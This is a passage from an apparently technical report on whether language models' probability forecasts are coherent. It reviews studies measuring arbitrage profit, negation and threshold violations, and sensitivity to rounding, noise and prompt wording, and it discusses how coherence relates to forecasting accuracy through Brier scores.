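Matta and colleagues used factual questions that take two steps to answer, such as "In which country was the director of *Fight Club* born?" They asked the model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking each full question 16 times and measured its confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They did the same for the second step alone, supplying the answer to the first, as in "In which country was David Fincher born?" The second question is easier, so they reasoned that confidence should be at least as high. It was lower on 31.0% of questions. In a smaller test of five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%.

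When the model stated its confidence as a number, the rate was only 4.9%. It was low because the model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, whether the answer was right or wrong, and not because its judgement was better. Two figures that are both about 1 cannot differ much, and the product rule holds trivially because 1 × 1 = 1.

The problem appears when we add up the confidences in different answers to a question, which should total no more than 1 because at most one answer can be correct. On a separate set of questions, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, as if the model had given six different answers confidences near 1. The sampling estimator can't fail this test because it uses each answer's share of the replies, and those shares add up to 1.

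Matta and colleagues attribute the 31% to the model rather than the measurement, which seems too strong. By their own reasoning, researchers can attribute such a figure to a model's beliefs only if the estimator gives the same result for different phrasings of a question, but their estimator's results changed by 16 points on average between paraphrases.

Sixteen replies is also a small sample. Suppose a model would give its favourite answer 60% of the time on the full question and 70% of the time on the second step. With 16 replies to each, the answer's share will still be higher on the full question about 22% of the time. Matta and colleagues report, as evidence against sampling noise, that inconsistency grew as they increased the number of replies from 4 to 16, but that result is for paraphrases rather than two-step questions.

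Temperature alone can create a violation. Suppose a model gives each of two answers to the second step a probability of 50%. On the full question, it gives one answer 40% and three others 20% each. The favourite answer has a lower probability on the full question, as it should. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 leaves the 50% unchanged but raises the 40% to 57%, so the favourite answer now has a higher probability on the full question than on the second step.

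Even the rule is not always valid. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to David Fincher and Quentin Tarantino having directed *Fight Club*. It assigns 100% probability to Tarantino having been born in the United States and 70% to Fincher having been born there. Its probability that the director was born there should be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%. When the model is told that Fincher was the director, that probability should fall to 70%. These probabilities are coherent, but the test counts a violation.

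### Rounding, noise and wording

Forecasts can look incoherent because of rounding, random variation between replies, or differences in wording. They can also contradict each other even after a tester has allowed for all of these.

Rounding can create only a limited arbitrage profit. The profit is the smallest amount such that the answers can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than that amount. Rounding coherent probabilities to whole percentages moves each answer by at most half a percentage point, so it can create a profit of at most 0.005. Probabilities of 12.5% and 87.5% for an event and its opposite reach this limit because they round up to 13% and 88%. Rounding to multiples of 5% can create a profit of up to 0.025. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which makes the effect negligible. The average profit they found for GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied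 most closely, was about 0.002, which rounding alone could have explained if the answers had been whole percentages.

Random variation in a model's answers is harder to deal with because it can create a profit for a trader but never a loss to offset it. Suppose the model's answers to "will it rain?" and "will it stay dry?" both average 50%, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. A trader can buy or sell a ticket on each outcome at the model's probability, and each ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens. The trader makes 3 cents by selling both tickets if the answers total 103%, or by buying both if they total 97%. Although the errors average zero, the trader's profit averages about 1.7 cents per ticket.

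Arbitrage profit is a convex function of the answers, so the average profit over several runs is at least as high as the profit from the average answers. A tester can reduce this effect by averaging the answers before looking for a Dutch book. In the rain example, averaging 25 replies to each question would cut the profit to about 0.003. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging up to five replies helped only a little, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Random variation therefore explains little of that model's incoherence.

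Noise can also shift the average answer. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models' errors resemble people's, and considers two theories of human judgement that might explain them. In both, people estimate a probability by sampling examples in their minds. One theory adds that they sometimes misread an example, counting a hit as a miss or the reverse. With a 5% chance of misreading, an event with a true probability of 20% gets an average estimate of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23%. A true probability of 30% becomes 32%, while 50% stays at 50%. In the other theory, people combine the examples with a prior expectation.

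If such a forecaster's underlying probabilities are 50% for rain, 20% for heavy rain and 30% for light rain, its average answers will be 50%, 23% and 32%. The two parts total 5 points more than the whole, and averaging more answers doesn't remove the excess. But the average answers for an event and its opposite still total 100%, because one shifts up by as much as the other shifts down. A model that passes the negation rule on average but assigns too much probability to the parts of an event may therefore have coherent underlying probabilities that it reports with noise.

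The frequentist metric of Paleka and colleagues allows for unbiased noise. When its imaginary forecaster uses 400 simulations to estimate a 50% chance, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points. If a model gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the metric is

|*p* + *q* − 1| / √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The pair fails if this exceeds 0.129. That threshold is 2.58 × 0.05, where 0.05 is 1/√400 and a normally distributed error exceeds 2.58 standard deviations only 1% of the time. The test is stricter for rare events, so answers of 2% and 94% fail although they are only 4 points short of 100%.

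The figure of 400 sets how strict the test is. It does not estimate how much any particular model's answers vary, which Paleka and colleagues leave to future work. A model that answers 50% and 58% every time will pass, and only repeating the questions would show that its contradiction is not random.

Repeating a question word for word can't show how much the answer depends on the wording. Pres and colleagues point out that models tend to agree with the user's stated opinions, and that each answer may look reasonable until someone compares it with the others. Even an irrelevant remark in the prompt can make forecasts less coherent. *Latent Coherence* therefore separates the variation caused by rewording from the discrepancy that persists across wordings. Suppose a model's direct forecast differs from the one implied by its conditional forecasts by 6, −5, 4 and −5 points in four wordings. The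 differences average zero, so the forecasts are unstable but do not conflict in a consistent direction. Differences of 6, 5, 7 and 6 points would show a stable contradiction.

Three of the seven models in *Latent Coherence* were persistently incoherent, by amounts that varied from question to question, so noise and wording can't explain all of it. But the two most coherent models show that a model can give nearly coherent answers even though it computes each one separately.

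### Option quotes and forecast ranges

Option prices can also violate the no-arbitrage conditions without offering anyone a profit. Dealers quote a bid, the price at which they will buy, and a higher ask, the price at which they will sell. Analysts often use the mid-price, halfway between the two, although a trader may be unable to deal at it. The calls that cost 14, 9 and 3 in the earlier example allowed a trader to buy a butterfly for −1. Suppose those were mid-prices:

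| Strike | Bid | Mid-price | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 110 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.3 |

A trader who buys the butterfly pays 14.4 and 3.3 for the outer calls and receives only 17.4 for the two middle ones. The butterfly now costs 0.3, so there is no arbitrage. Prices of 14.4, 8.7 and 3.3 lie within the quotes and satisfy all the conditions. Whenever such prices exist, no trader can lock in a profit at the quoted bids and asks.

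Some violations come from old prices. If one option last traded in the morning and its neighbour traded after the market fell, their prices reflect different market conditions. *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices* also found persistent mild arbitrage in several years of data on major currencies, mostly caused by overpriced one-day options. The paper tentatively attributes this to the data provider's method of cleaning prices. If so, the fault was in the data rather than the market, just as a poor estimator can make a model's beliefs look incoherent.

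Forecasters can quote a bid and an ask too. A forecast of "between 40% and 50%" then means that the forecaster would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens for 40 cents, or sell one for 50. The forecaster avoids sure loss if no set of bets at these prices guarantees a trader a profit, which is true when at least one coherent set of probabilities fits within the ranges.

Suppose a model gives probability ranges of 40–50% for "above 100" and 45–55% for "above 110". The midpoints, 45% and 50%, are incoherent because "above 110" cannot be more likely than "above 100". But the ranges also contain coherent pairs, such as 47% and 46%, so the model avoids sure loss. Full coherence also requires each range to exclude values that the other rules out. The probability of "above 100" must be at least 45%, and that of "above 110" at most 50%, so a fully coherent forecaster would narrow both ranges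 to 45–50%.

Arbitrage profit is also the smallest amount by which someone would have to widen every answer, in both directions, for the forecaster to avoid sure loss. The answers of 70%, 45% and 50% in the earlier example had an arbitrage profit of 0.025, so adding 2.5 points on each side would be enough. But a model can avoid sure loss by answering "between 0% and 100%" to every question, so a tester who accepts ranges must also report how wide they are.

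The comparison with markets has a limit, because traders tend to eliminate an arbitrage by exploiting it. On 12 June 2020, S&P 500 options allowed arbitrage at quoted prices for about 15 minutes, starting shortly before the stock market closed. Nobody makes money by correcting a language model's answers, so a contradiction can remain until the developer changes the model.

Option prices can be coherent without coming from a single set of beliefs. Traders disagree with each other, but their prices mostly satisfy the no-arbitrage conditions because traders profit from violations and remove them by trading. A language model might likewise give coherent answers without one underlying set of beliefs, but something would have to enforce the coherence.

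### Limited logical ability

Coherence can require more logical ability than any forecaster has. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit could sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%.

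Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as the prices of shares that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true. The reasoner updates the prices each day as it has more time to think. It meets the standard if no trader using a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard and prove that its probabilities become coherent in the limit.

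They also want a good reasoner to be roughly coherent before it knows the answers. Suppose one statement is that a program outputs 0 and another is that it outputs 1. Once the reasoner recognises that both can't be true, the probabilities it gives them should total at most 100%, even if nobody has had time to run the program.

The standard is too weak as a test of forecasts, because it limits profits over an endless series of days and no finite set of answers can violate it. The algorithm is also impractical. But the idea of limiting the trader's abilities is useful. It takes very little reasoning to see that a share can't be more likely to end above 110 than above 100, so getting these in the wrong order is a worse failure than a contradiction that emerges only after a long computation on hundreds of joint questions. A tester could separately report the profit from comparing two or three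 answers and the profit that the full linear program finds.

### One role at a time

A language model may give a start-up a much lower chance of success when it answers as a cautious actuary than when it answers as an enthusiastic investor, and it isn't clear that the two forecasts should agree. Andrews therefore suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that batch. This also addresses Dragonevskiy's point that a model may imitate different authors in different answers.

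Andrews and Sarkar assigned the same role in every session and still found incoherence, so differences between assigned roles can't fully explain it. The model may not keep entirely to the assigned role, though, since other parts of the prompt can suggest a different one. Most users don't assign a role, and the model may answer an anxious investor in a different role from a confident one without either investor knowing.

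Matta and colleagues argue that a contradiction between answers still counts when the answers come from separate conversations, because all the questions are about the same world. Someone who tells one friend that there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and another that there is a 40% chance of both rain and cold weather tomorrow, has contradicted themselves even if the friends never meet.

### Acting on the answers

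People who use a model's forecasts may not care whether those forecasts reflect its beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. They used fresh sessions to imitate ordinary use, in which different people ask different questions.

Suppose an insurer asks a model, in separate chats, how likely a river is to rise more than 2 metres above its normal level next year, and how likely it is to rise more than 3 metres. The model answers 10% and 14%. Relying on these figures, the insurer sells $1 million of cover against a rise of more than 2 metres for $100,000, and buys $1 million of cover against a rise of more than 3 metres for $140,000. It will lose at least $40,000 however high the river rises. The loss is the same whether the answers came from contradictory beliefs, random variation or a difference in wording.

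Matta and colleagues therefore argue that incoherence from any source rules out uses that depend on coherent probabilities, such as passing a question to a stronger model when confidence is low. This seems too strict for small violations. If the insurer leaves a margin of 5 percentage points in its prices, an inconsistency of half a point will do little harm.

The source of the incoherence matters to anyone trying to fix it. Asking for more decimal places reduces rounding error, and averaging repeated answers reduces random variation, but neither removes a stable contradiction. The source also matters to researchers who want models to be honest about their confidence. Keeling and Street note that this goal requires measuring a model's own confidence, not just obtaining useful numbers from it. A coherence test can't establish that a model's reported probabilities match its own confidence,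 because a model that always reported the probabilities of some imaginary forecaster could pass.

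## How often current models give incoherent forecasts

In published studies, language models contradict themselves on anywhere from under 1% to over 90% of question groups. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers asked the questions and what they counted as a failure.

Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in 2023, and Paleka and colleagues found them in the models of 2024, but these results no longer describe current models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on the 2024 checks for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model's average arbitrage metric was 0.043 on the negation rule, more than four times the level that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure, and 0.010 on the consequence rule, which covers thresholds and deadlines. The form of the rules probably explains part of this gap.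 Negation is an equation, so almost any error in either answer breaks it, while the consequence rule is an inequality, which an error breaks only by putting the two answers in the wrong order.

### Fourteen questions about one share

The most thorough test of recent models is Andrews and Sarkar's September 2026 study of share returns. They drew 50 trading dates between 15 August and 23 December 2025 and two shares for each date, giving 100 share-date pairs. Most of their experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released on 5 August, before any of these dates, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

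Andrews and Sarkar divided each return by the share's standard deviation over the previous 60 trading days and sorted the results into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Four ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1" and "not below −1". Three of the 14 are threshold questions about whether the return will be at least −1, at least 0 or at least 1. They asked about each of the 14 events in a fresh session, then used their linear program to find the arbitrage profit for all 14 answers.

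For GPT-OSS-120B, the average profit was 0.002067, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0015 to 0.0027. On average, changing each of the model's 14 answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points would make them coherent. The profit was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 share-days, at least 0.005 for 15 of them and at least 0.01 for 6.

The other 14 models all did worse. Mistral Small 3.2 came last with an average of 0.1994, so at least one of its 14 answers was typically wrong by about 20 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse than GPT-OSS-120B, although they are much more capable, so coherence on this test does not simply follow general ability. However, each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, and some may have reasoned far less than others before answering. Chance explains little of the variation, since the confidence interval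 for the difference in profit excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models.

### What seems to go wrong

An example from the start of this report suggests a possible cause. In a case that Andrews and Sarkar present as particularly incoherent, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 for the two combined. These figures equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 past returns. The model seems to have used the fraction of past returns in each range as its forecast, but counted inconsistently. It counted 24 and 23 returns in the two narrow ranges, which makes 47, but 49 in the wide one in a separate session.

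Counting would also explain why 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same in all five runs. Averaging the runs would largely cancel random errors, which vary between runs, but not a miscount repeated in every run.

Andrews and Sarkar then changed the prompt in several ways while keeping the 14 events the same:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
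| Tell the model to count them, then apply its judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Close to zero |

The first two results fit the counting explanation. A model can't miscount when it is given the counts, but if it must adjust them by its own judgement, it does so separately in each session, and nothing keeps the adjustments consistent. A headline probably has a similar effect, because the model estimates how much the news matters separately for each question.

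When all 14 questions appeared together, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give coherent forecasts when given all the questions at once. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that few users ask this way. Someone who asks a single question cannot see how the model would have answered the other 13.

Irrelevant remarks also made the model less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and most of the notes significantly raised the profit. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

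The second note could cause contradictions by pulling the probabilities of an event and its opposite towards the same number. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 30% and its opposite 70%, and the note pulls each answer a fifth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 38% and 70%, which total 108% and allow an arbitrage profit of 0.04. Even if a user's optimism is weak evidence that the share will rise, a model that treats it as evidence should lower the probability of a fall by as much as it raises the probability of a rise.

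These experiments all used the most coherent of the 15 models, and another model might respond differently. Andrews and Sarkar also note that the ranking of the 15 might change under other prompts.

### Joint questions

When Andrews and Sarkar added the 16 questions about two shares at once to the 14 about each share, the average profit rose by 0.00244. Some increase was to be expected, because extra questions can never lower the profit.

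Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions to separate the effect of the links between questions from the effect of the number of questions. Each set contained four questions about the range of one share's return and four joint questions. In the linked sets, the joint questions divided up a single event. For example, they covered the probabilities that share A would fall below −1 while share B ended in each of its four ranges. Those four probabilities must add up to the probability that share A falls below −1. In the other sets, the joint questions belonged to four different events, so no such sum applied. Profits were 0.00097 higher on average in the linked sets. A similar comparison for one share over two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

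The model answered each question separately and had no information about which set the question belonged to, so this result doesn't mean that links between questions confuse it. The linked sets have one more equation to satisfy, and checking it reveals errors that checks on the other sets miss. A model that looks coherent on simple questions may therefore have many undetected errors.

When the prompt showed both shares' past returns, however, the model became less coherent even on the 14 questions about just one of them. Forecasts for the next day were also significantly more coherent when the prompt mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two. Differences this arbitrary suggest that a small gap between two models' scores is weak evidence that one is more coherent.

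### Series of thresholds

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested threshold questions directly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and the older Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They wrote ten series of six questions, such as whether Russia would control at least 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of Donbas at the end of that month. They also wrote ten pairs of questions about an event and its opposite, and ten pairs about the same event in different words.

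When the models answered in separate chats, their forecasts failed in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the models could see their earlier answers in the same conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma failed only one of 30 scenarios.

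Filbry and colleagues ignore the size of each failure, reasoning that a trader who has found a sure profit can make it as large as they like by raising the stakes. But this means a model whose forecasts are out of order by 1 point counts the same as one whose forecasts are out by 20. The Donbas answers allow an arbitrage profit of 0.10, about fifty times GPT-OSS-120B's average on share returns. Most of the other threshold examples in their paper are out by 10 points and one is out by 30, although published examples may well be worse than typical ones. The test also doesn't separate stable contradictions from random variation between chats.

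*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports almost the opposite result for models available up to October 2025. It tests them on Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets. For nested outcomes, such as a series of bitcoin prices, a model's score is the share of neighbouring outcomes that it puts in the right order. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.999, GPT-4o scored 0.930, and Grok-3-Mini scored 0.901, the lowest of the 21 models and settings tested. For sets of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, each of the 21 gave probabilities that added up to about 100% in more than 99% of sets.

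The two studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because they measure coherence differently. A series of six thresholds has five neighbouring pairs, and Filbry and colleagues count the whole series as a failure if any pair is out of order. If each pair independently had a 13% chance of being out of order, about half of all such series would fail, but the same answers would score 0.87 on Prophet Arena's measure.

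The models in Prophet Arena also had an easier task. Each one forecast all the outcomes of an event, apparently in a single reply, after reading a summary of recent news and the current market prices. Traders have an incentive to remove contradictions from those prices, so a model that stays close to the prices will seldom give incoherent forecasts. The few remaining failures on exclusive outcomes may come from labeling errors, since a language model decided which outcomes were exclusive. Strong and weak models have nearly identical scores, between 0.993 and 0.996, which suggests that the same few sets cause trouble for all of them.

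A forecaster can also describe a distribution with quantiles, such as the inflation rate with a 10% chance of being exceeded and the rate with a 50% chance. The first must be at least as high as the second. Quantiles contain the same information as threshold probabilities, so a tester could check one against the other. No published test seems to have checked whether the quantiles that 2025 or 2026 models give are in order or agree with the same models' threshold forecasts.

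### Changing the evidence instead of the event

Cho and Koshiyama (2026) found in *OptimismBench* that five models rarely broke the rule that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A. In English, the error rate was zero for Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. But the same models erred 28 to 33% of the time on "dose-response" questions, where a probability should rise or fall steadily as the evidence grows stronger. In other languages, that rate reached 47%.

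The conjunction questions are the closer match to option strikes. A share that ends above 110 has ended above both 100 and 110, so the threshold rule is a special case of the conjunction rule. It is usually harder to satisfy, because the probabilities for two neighbouring thresholds can be almost equal and a small error can reverse their order, whereas "A and B" may be much less likely than A.

Dose-response questions keep the event the same and change the evidence over four steps. For example, a model might estimate how likely a student is to pass an exam if the student has completed one, two, three or four practice exams. Each estimate is conditional on a different situation, so the laws of probability do not require the estimates to rise with the number of practice exams, although one would expect them to. A forecaster might think that a student who needed a third practice exam was probably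 struggling. A trader could not make a sure profit from falling estimates, because the bets would be on different students.

Cho and Koshiyama conclude that training improves one-step coherence more easily than consistent reasoning over several steps. The high reversal rates may well reflect poor judgement, but counting reversals is closer to FutureSearch's plausibility checks than to a coherence test, and it does not measure how often models get thresholds in the wrong order.

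### When there is nothing to count

The main part of OptimismBench tests the negation rule. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work and public policy, and asked models separately for the probability that the good outcome would happen and the probability that it would not. In one scenario, a person has kept up a home exercise routine for two weeks, and the question is whether they will continue. For all 16 models in the main comparison, the average sum of the two probabilities differed significantly from 100%. The averages ranged from 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash.

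Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism. That seems mistaken, because overrating failure raises the total just as much as overrating success. For instance, they class Claude Haiku 4.5 as optimistic, although its forecasts averaged just under 50% for success and about 56% for failure. The totals are still a good measure of incoherence.

GPT-OSS-120B's totals in this test averaged 106.3%, which implies an average arbitrage profit of at least 0.03. That is about fifteen times its figure for share returns, even though each scenario here involved only two questions instead of 14. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50%, but including them would change the average total by at most 1.3 points.

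This gap again suggests that counting kept the model's errors small on share returns. Cho and Koshiyama also wrote 15 scenarios that state the relevant probability, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the totals came to 100%. A model forecasting a share return can use 60 earlier returns, but one forecasting whether someone will keep exercising has no such list and must make the same judgement twice in separate sessions. Most questions people ask about politics or technology are more like the exercise question, so the average of 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B probably understates how incoherent the model is in ordinary use.

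Even for the negation rule, results for closely related models can differ widely. *Beyond Calibration* cites an earlier finding that GPT-5 follows the rule almost perfectly, but in OptimismBench, GPT-5.4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to 110% on average.

### Research agents

FutureSearch's claim that leading agents rarely fail logical checks is about systems that research a question before answering it. No published study seems to have given such agents a coherence test like Andrews and Sarkar's, so there is no independent figure to compare with the claim. The claim may well be true of the questions agents usually receive, because their instructions often rule out the most common contradictions.

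The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, says that the probabilities for a multiple-choice question should sum to one. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) must submit its forecasts for all of a question's dates together, so it can compare them before answering. Its prompt also says that uncertainty should increase for later dates. That rule resembles the calendar condition for options, but it is wrong when a forecaster is less uncertain about later values, as can happen with inflation.

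The research itself could make forecasts more coherent or less. An agent that finds the same market price or official projection each time has a common starting point for related questions. But a single news headline made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent, and an agent may read dozens of articles, different ones for each question.

Agents can also lose the benefit of answering related questions together if they split the questions among several models and then combine the answers. When Kotawala tested this with four mid-tier models and 1,876 groups of questions, the combined forecasts were incoherent in 33 to 94% of groups, even though Kotawala had first made each model's own answers coherent. These rates include tiny violations, but some errors were very large. Errors were largest for sets of exclusive outcomes and smallest for conjunctions. For example, one system asked four specialists which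 kind of company would have the largest US stock market listing by an AI start-up in 2026. Each specialist saw only its own category and did not know that the four categories covered every possibility, and their probabilities added up to 250%.

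## Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that gets a better total Brier score whatever happens. De Finetti proved this, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by stating the probabilities they believe. But the theorem does not show that a coherent forecaster will beat an incoherent one, and the evidence that coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate is weaker than the reported correlations suggest.

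### The dominance theorem

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of dry weather. If it rains, the first answer scores 0.16 and the second 0.36, for a total of 0.52. If it stays dry, the two scores swap and the total is the same. Answering 50% to both questions would score 0.25 twice, or 0.50 in total, so the model does 0.02 worse whether or not it rains.

Not every coherent replacement lowers the total in both cases. Changing only the second answer, to 40%, would also make the forecasts coherent, but the total would then be 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't.

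The right replacement is the nearest coherent forecast, which can be found geometrically. Let the forecast be the point (0.6, 0.6), and the two possible outcomes be (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for dry weather. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. Coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between the two outcomes, and the nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The segment joining these two forecasts meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance from the original forecast to either outcome is 0.02 + 0.50, where 0.50 is the squared distance from the replacement to that outcome.

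With more questions, the line becomes a convex region with the possible outcomes at its corners. Moving a forecast to the nearest point of the region reduces its squared distance to every corner by at least the square of the distance moved. In the earlier example of 45% for "above 100" and 50% for "above 110", both answers move to 47.5%. The total Brier score improves by 0.05125 if the share price ends between 100 and 110, and by 0.00125 otherwise. Predd and colleagues also prove that any change to a coherent set of forecasts worsens the total score in at least one outcome.

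The guaranteed gain is a squared distance, so if forecasts become more coherent and every error is ten times smaller, the gain is a hundred times smaller. GPT-OSS-120B's average arbitrage profit on share returns is about 0.002. For a set of forecasts with that profit, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.002², or 0.000004, per question, compared with a Brier score of about 0.2.

### Coherent but useless

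The theorem compares incoherent forecasts with a corrected version of the same forecasts, not with another forecaster's. A forecaster who gives 90% to rain and 15% to dry weather is incoherent, while one who gives 50% to each is coherent. But if it rains on 90% of such days, the incoherent forecaster is more accurate, with a total Brier score that averages about 0.18, while the coherent forecaster's is always 0.50.

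A forecaster who answers 50% to every question on a list of unrelated questions is coherent and gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each, however easy the questions are. A forecaster who is certain of one detailed scenario is also coherent, but gets the worst possible score of 1 on every question where the scenario turns out to be wrong.

Adding a calibration test would not catch the first of these forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives the example of two questions whose true probabilities are 90% and 10%. Answering 50% to both is perfectly calibrated, but its expected Brier score of 0.25 is worse than the 0.10 expected from answering 100% and 0%, which is overconfident.

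### Correlations among AI forecasters

Three studies compare the incoherence of AI forecasters with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were more accurate:

| Study | Forecasters | Measure of incoherence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Language models of 2024 | Arbitrage metric, all ten rules | 0.62 and 0.49 on two sets of questions |
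| Andrews and Sarkar | 15 recent models | Arbitrage profit | 0.91 (ranks) |
| FutureSearch | 9 research agents | Points moved by a reviewing model | 0.85 (ranks) |

The 2024 correlations, now mainly of historical interest, varied widely between rules. For the conditional rule, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. For the consequence rule, which is the closest to the option conditions, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.21. Paleka and colleagues calculated 40 correlations for individual rules, using two metrics and two sets of questions, so the highest is probably partly due to chance.

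Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, provides a counterexample. Grok-3-Mini was the worst of the tested models at putting neighbouring thresholds in order, but its Brier score of 0.189 was better than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. These differences are small and could be due to chance. The models had also seen market prices, which alone scored 0.187, so a model could forecast fairly well by staying close to the market.

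The two high correlations from 2026 are based on few forecasters. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.75 to 0.97 for the rank correlation of 0.91 among 15 models, and about 0.4 to 0.97 for the one of 0.85 among nine agents. Even these intervals are too narrow because they treat the forecasters as independent, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI built ten of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, and some of FutureSearch's agents run the same model in different software.

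FutureSearch's result also depends heavily on its best and worst agents. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 came first on both consistency and accuracy, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 came last on both. Without these two, the rank correlation would be about 0.68, which is not statistically significant with only seven agents. These seven include the closely matched agents that a customer would find hardest to choose between.

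### Care, capability and recall

More capable models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues checked this by correlating their forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the arbitrage metric, so in 2024 a test that contained no forecasts was nearly as good a guide to forecasting accuracy. The alternative frequentist metric correlated more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

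General capability is a less likely explanation for Andrews and Sarkar's result, because GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than much more capable models. A narrower skill could explain it: accurately counting how many past returns fell in each range. The next day's share return is nearly unpredictable, so a model can do about as well as anyone by counting accurately, and accurate counts are also coherent. If returns were normally distributed, a forecaster who knew only the distribution would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 questions, and the 15 models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Coherence and accuracy on this task may therefore both largely measure careful counting, which would be little help in predicting an election.

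Memory could also create a correlation. A model that remembered an outcome from its training data would give it a probability near 100%, which is accurate and easy to keep coherent. Several of Andrews and Sarkar's models were trained on data from after the test dates, though Brier scores around 0.2 suggest that they recalled few outcomes. FutureSearch raises the same concern about Claude Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, but FutureSearch ran several tests for leaked answers and found none.

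### Measuring both on the same answers

When researchers calculate coherence and accuracy from the same answers, as Andrews and Sarkar did, the dominance theorem alone creates a correlation between the two. To become coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, would typically have had to change at least one of its 14 answers by about 20 points. Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts would therefore have improved its Brier score by at least 0.0028 per question on average, and possibly by much more. The gap between the best and worst of the 15 models was 0.019. Incoherence could thus directly account for a good part of a very incoherent model's poor score, but the most coherent models have far too little of it to explain how they rank against each other.

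Even random answers can produce a correlation between coherence and accuracy. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, re-examined a study in which 35 students forecast snooker matches. They replaced the students' answers with random numbers and still found average correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 between accuracy and two of the study's three measures of coherence. Testing coherence on some questions and accuracy on others avoids this problem.

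### Points moved

FutureSearch's nine agents each answered 1,430 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. They researched the questions in a frozen copy of the web so that they could not look up the outcomes. The reviewing model then changed the forecasts by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question for the agent built on Claude Opus 5 and 2.04 for the one built on Claude Sonnet 5.

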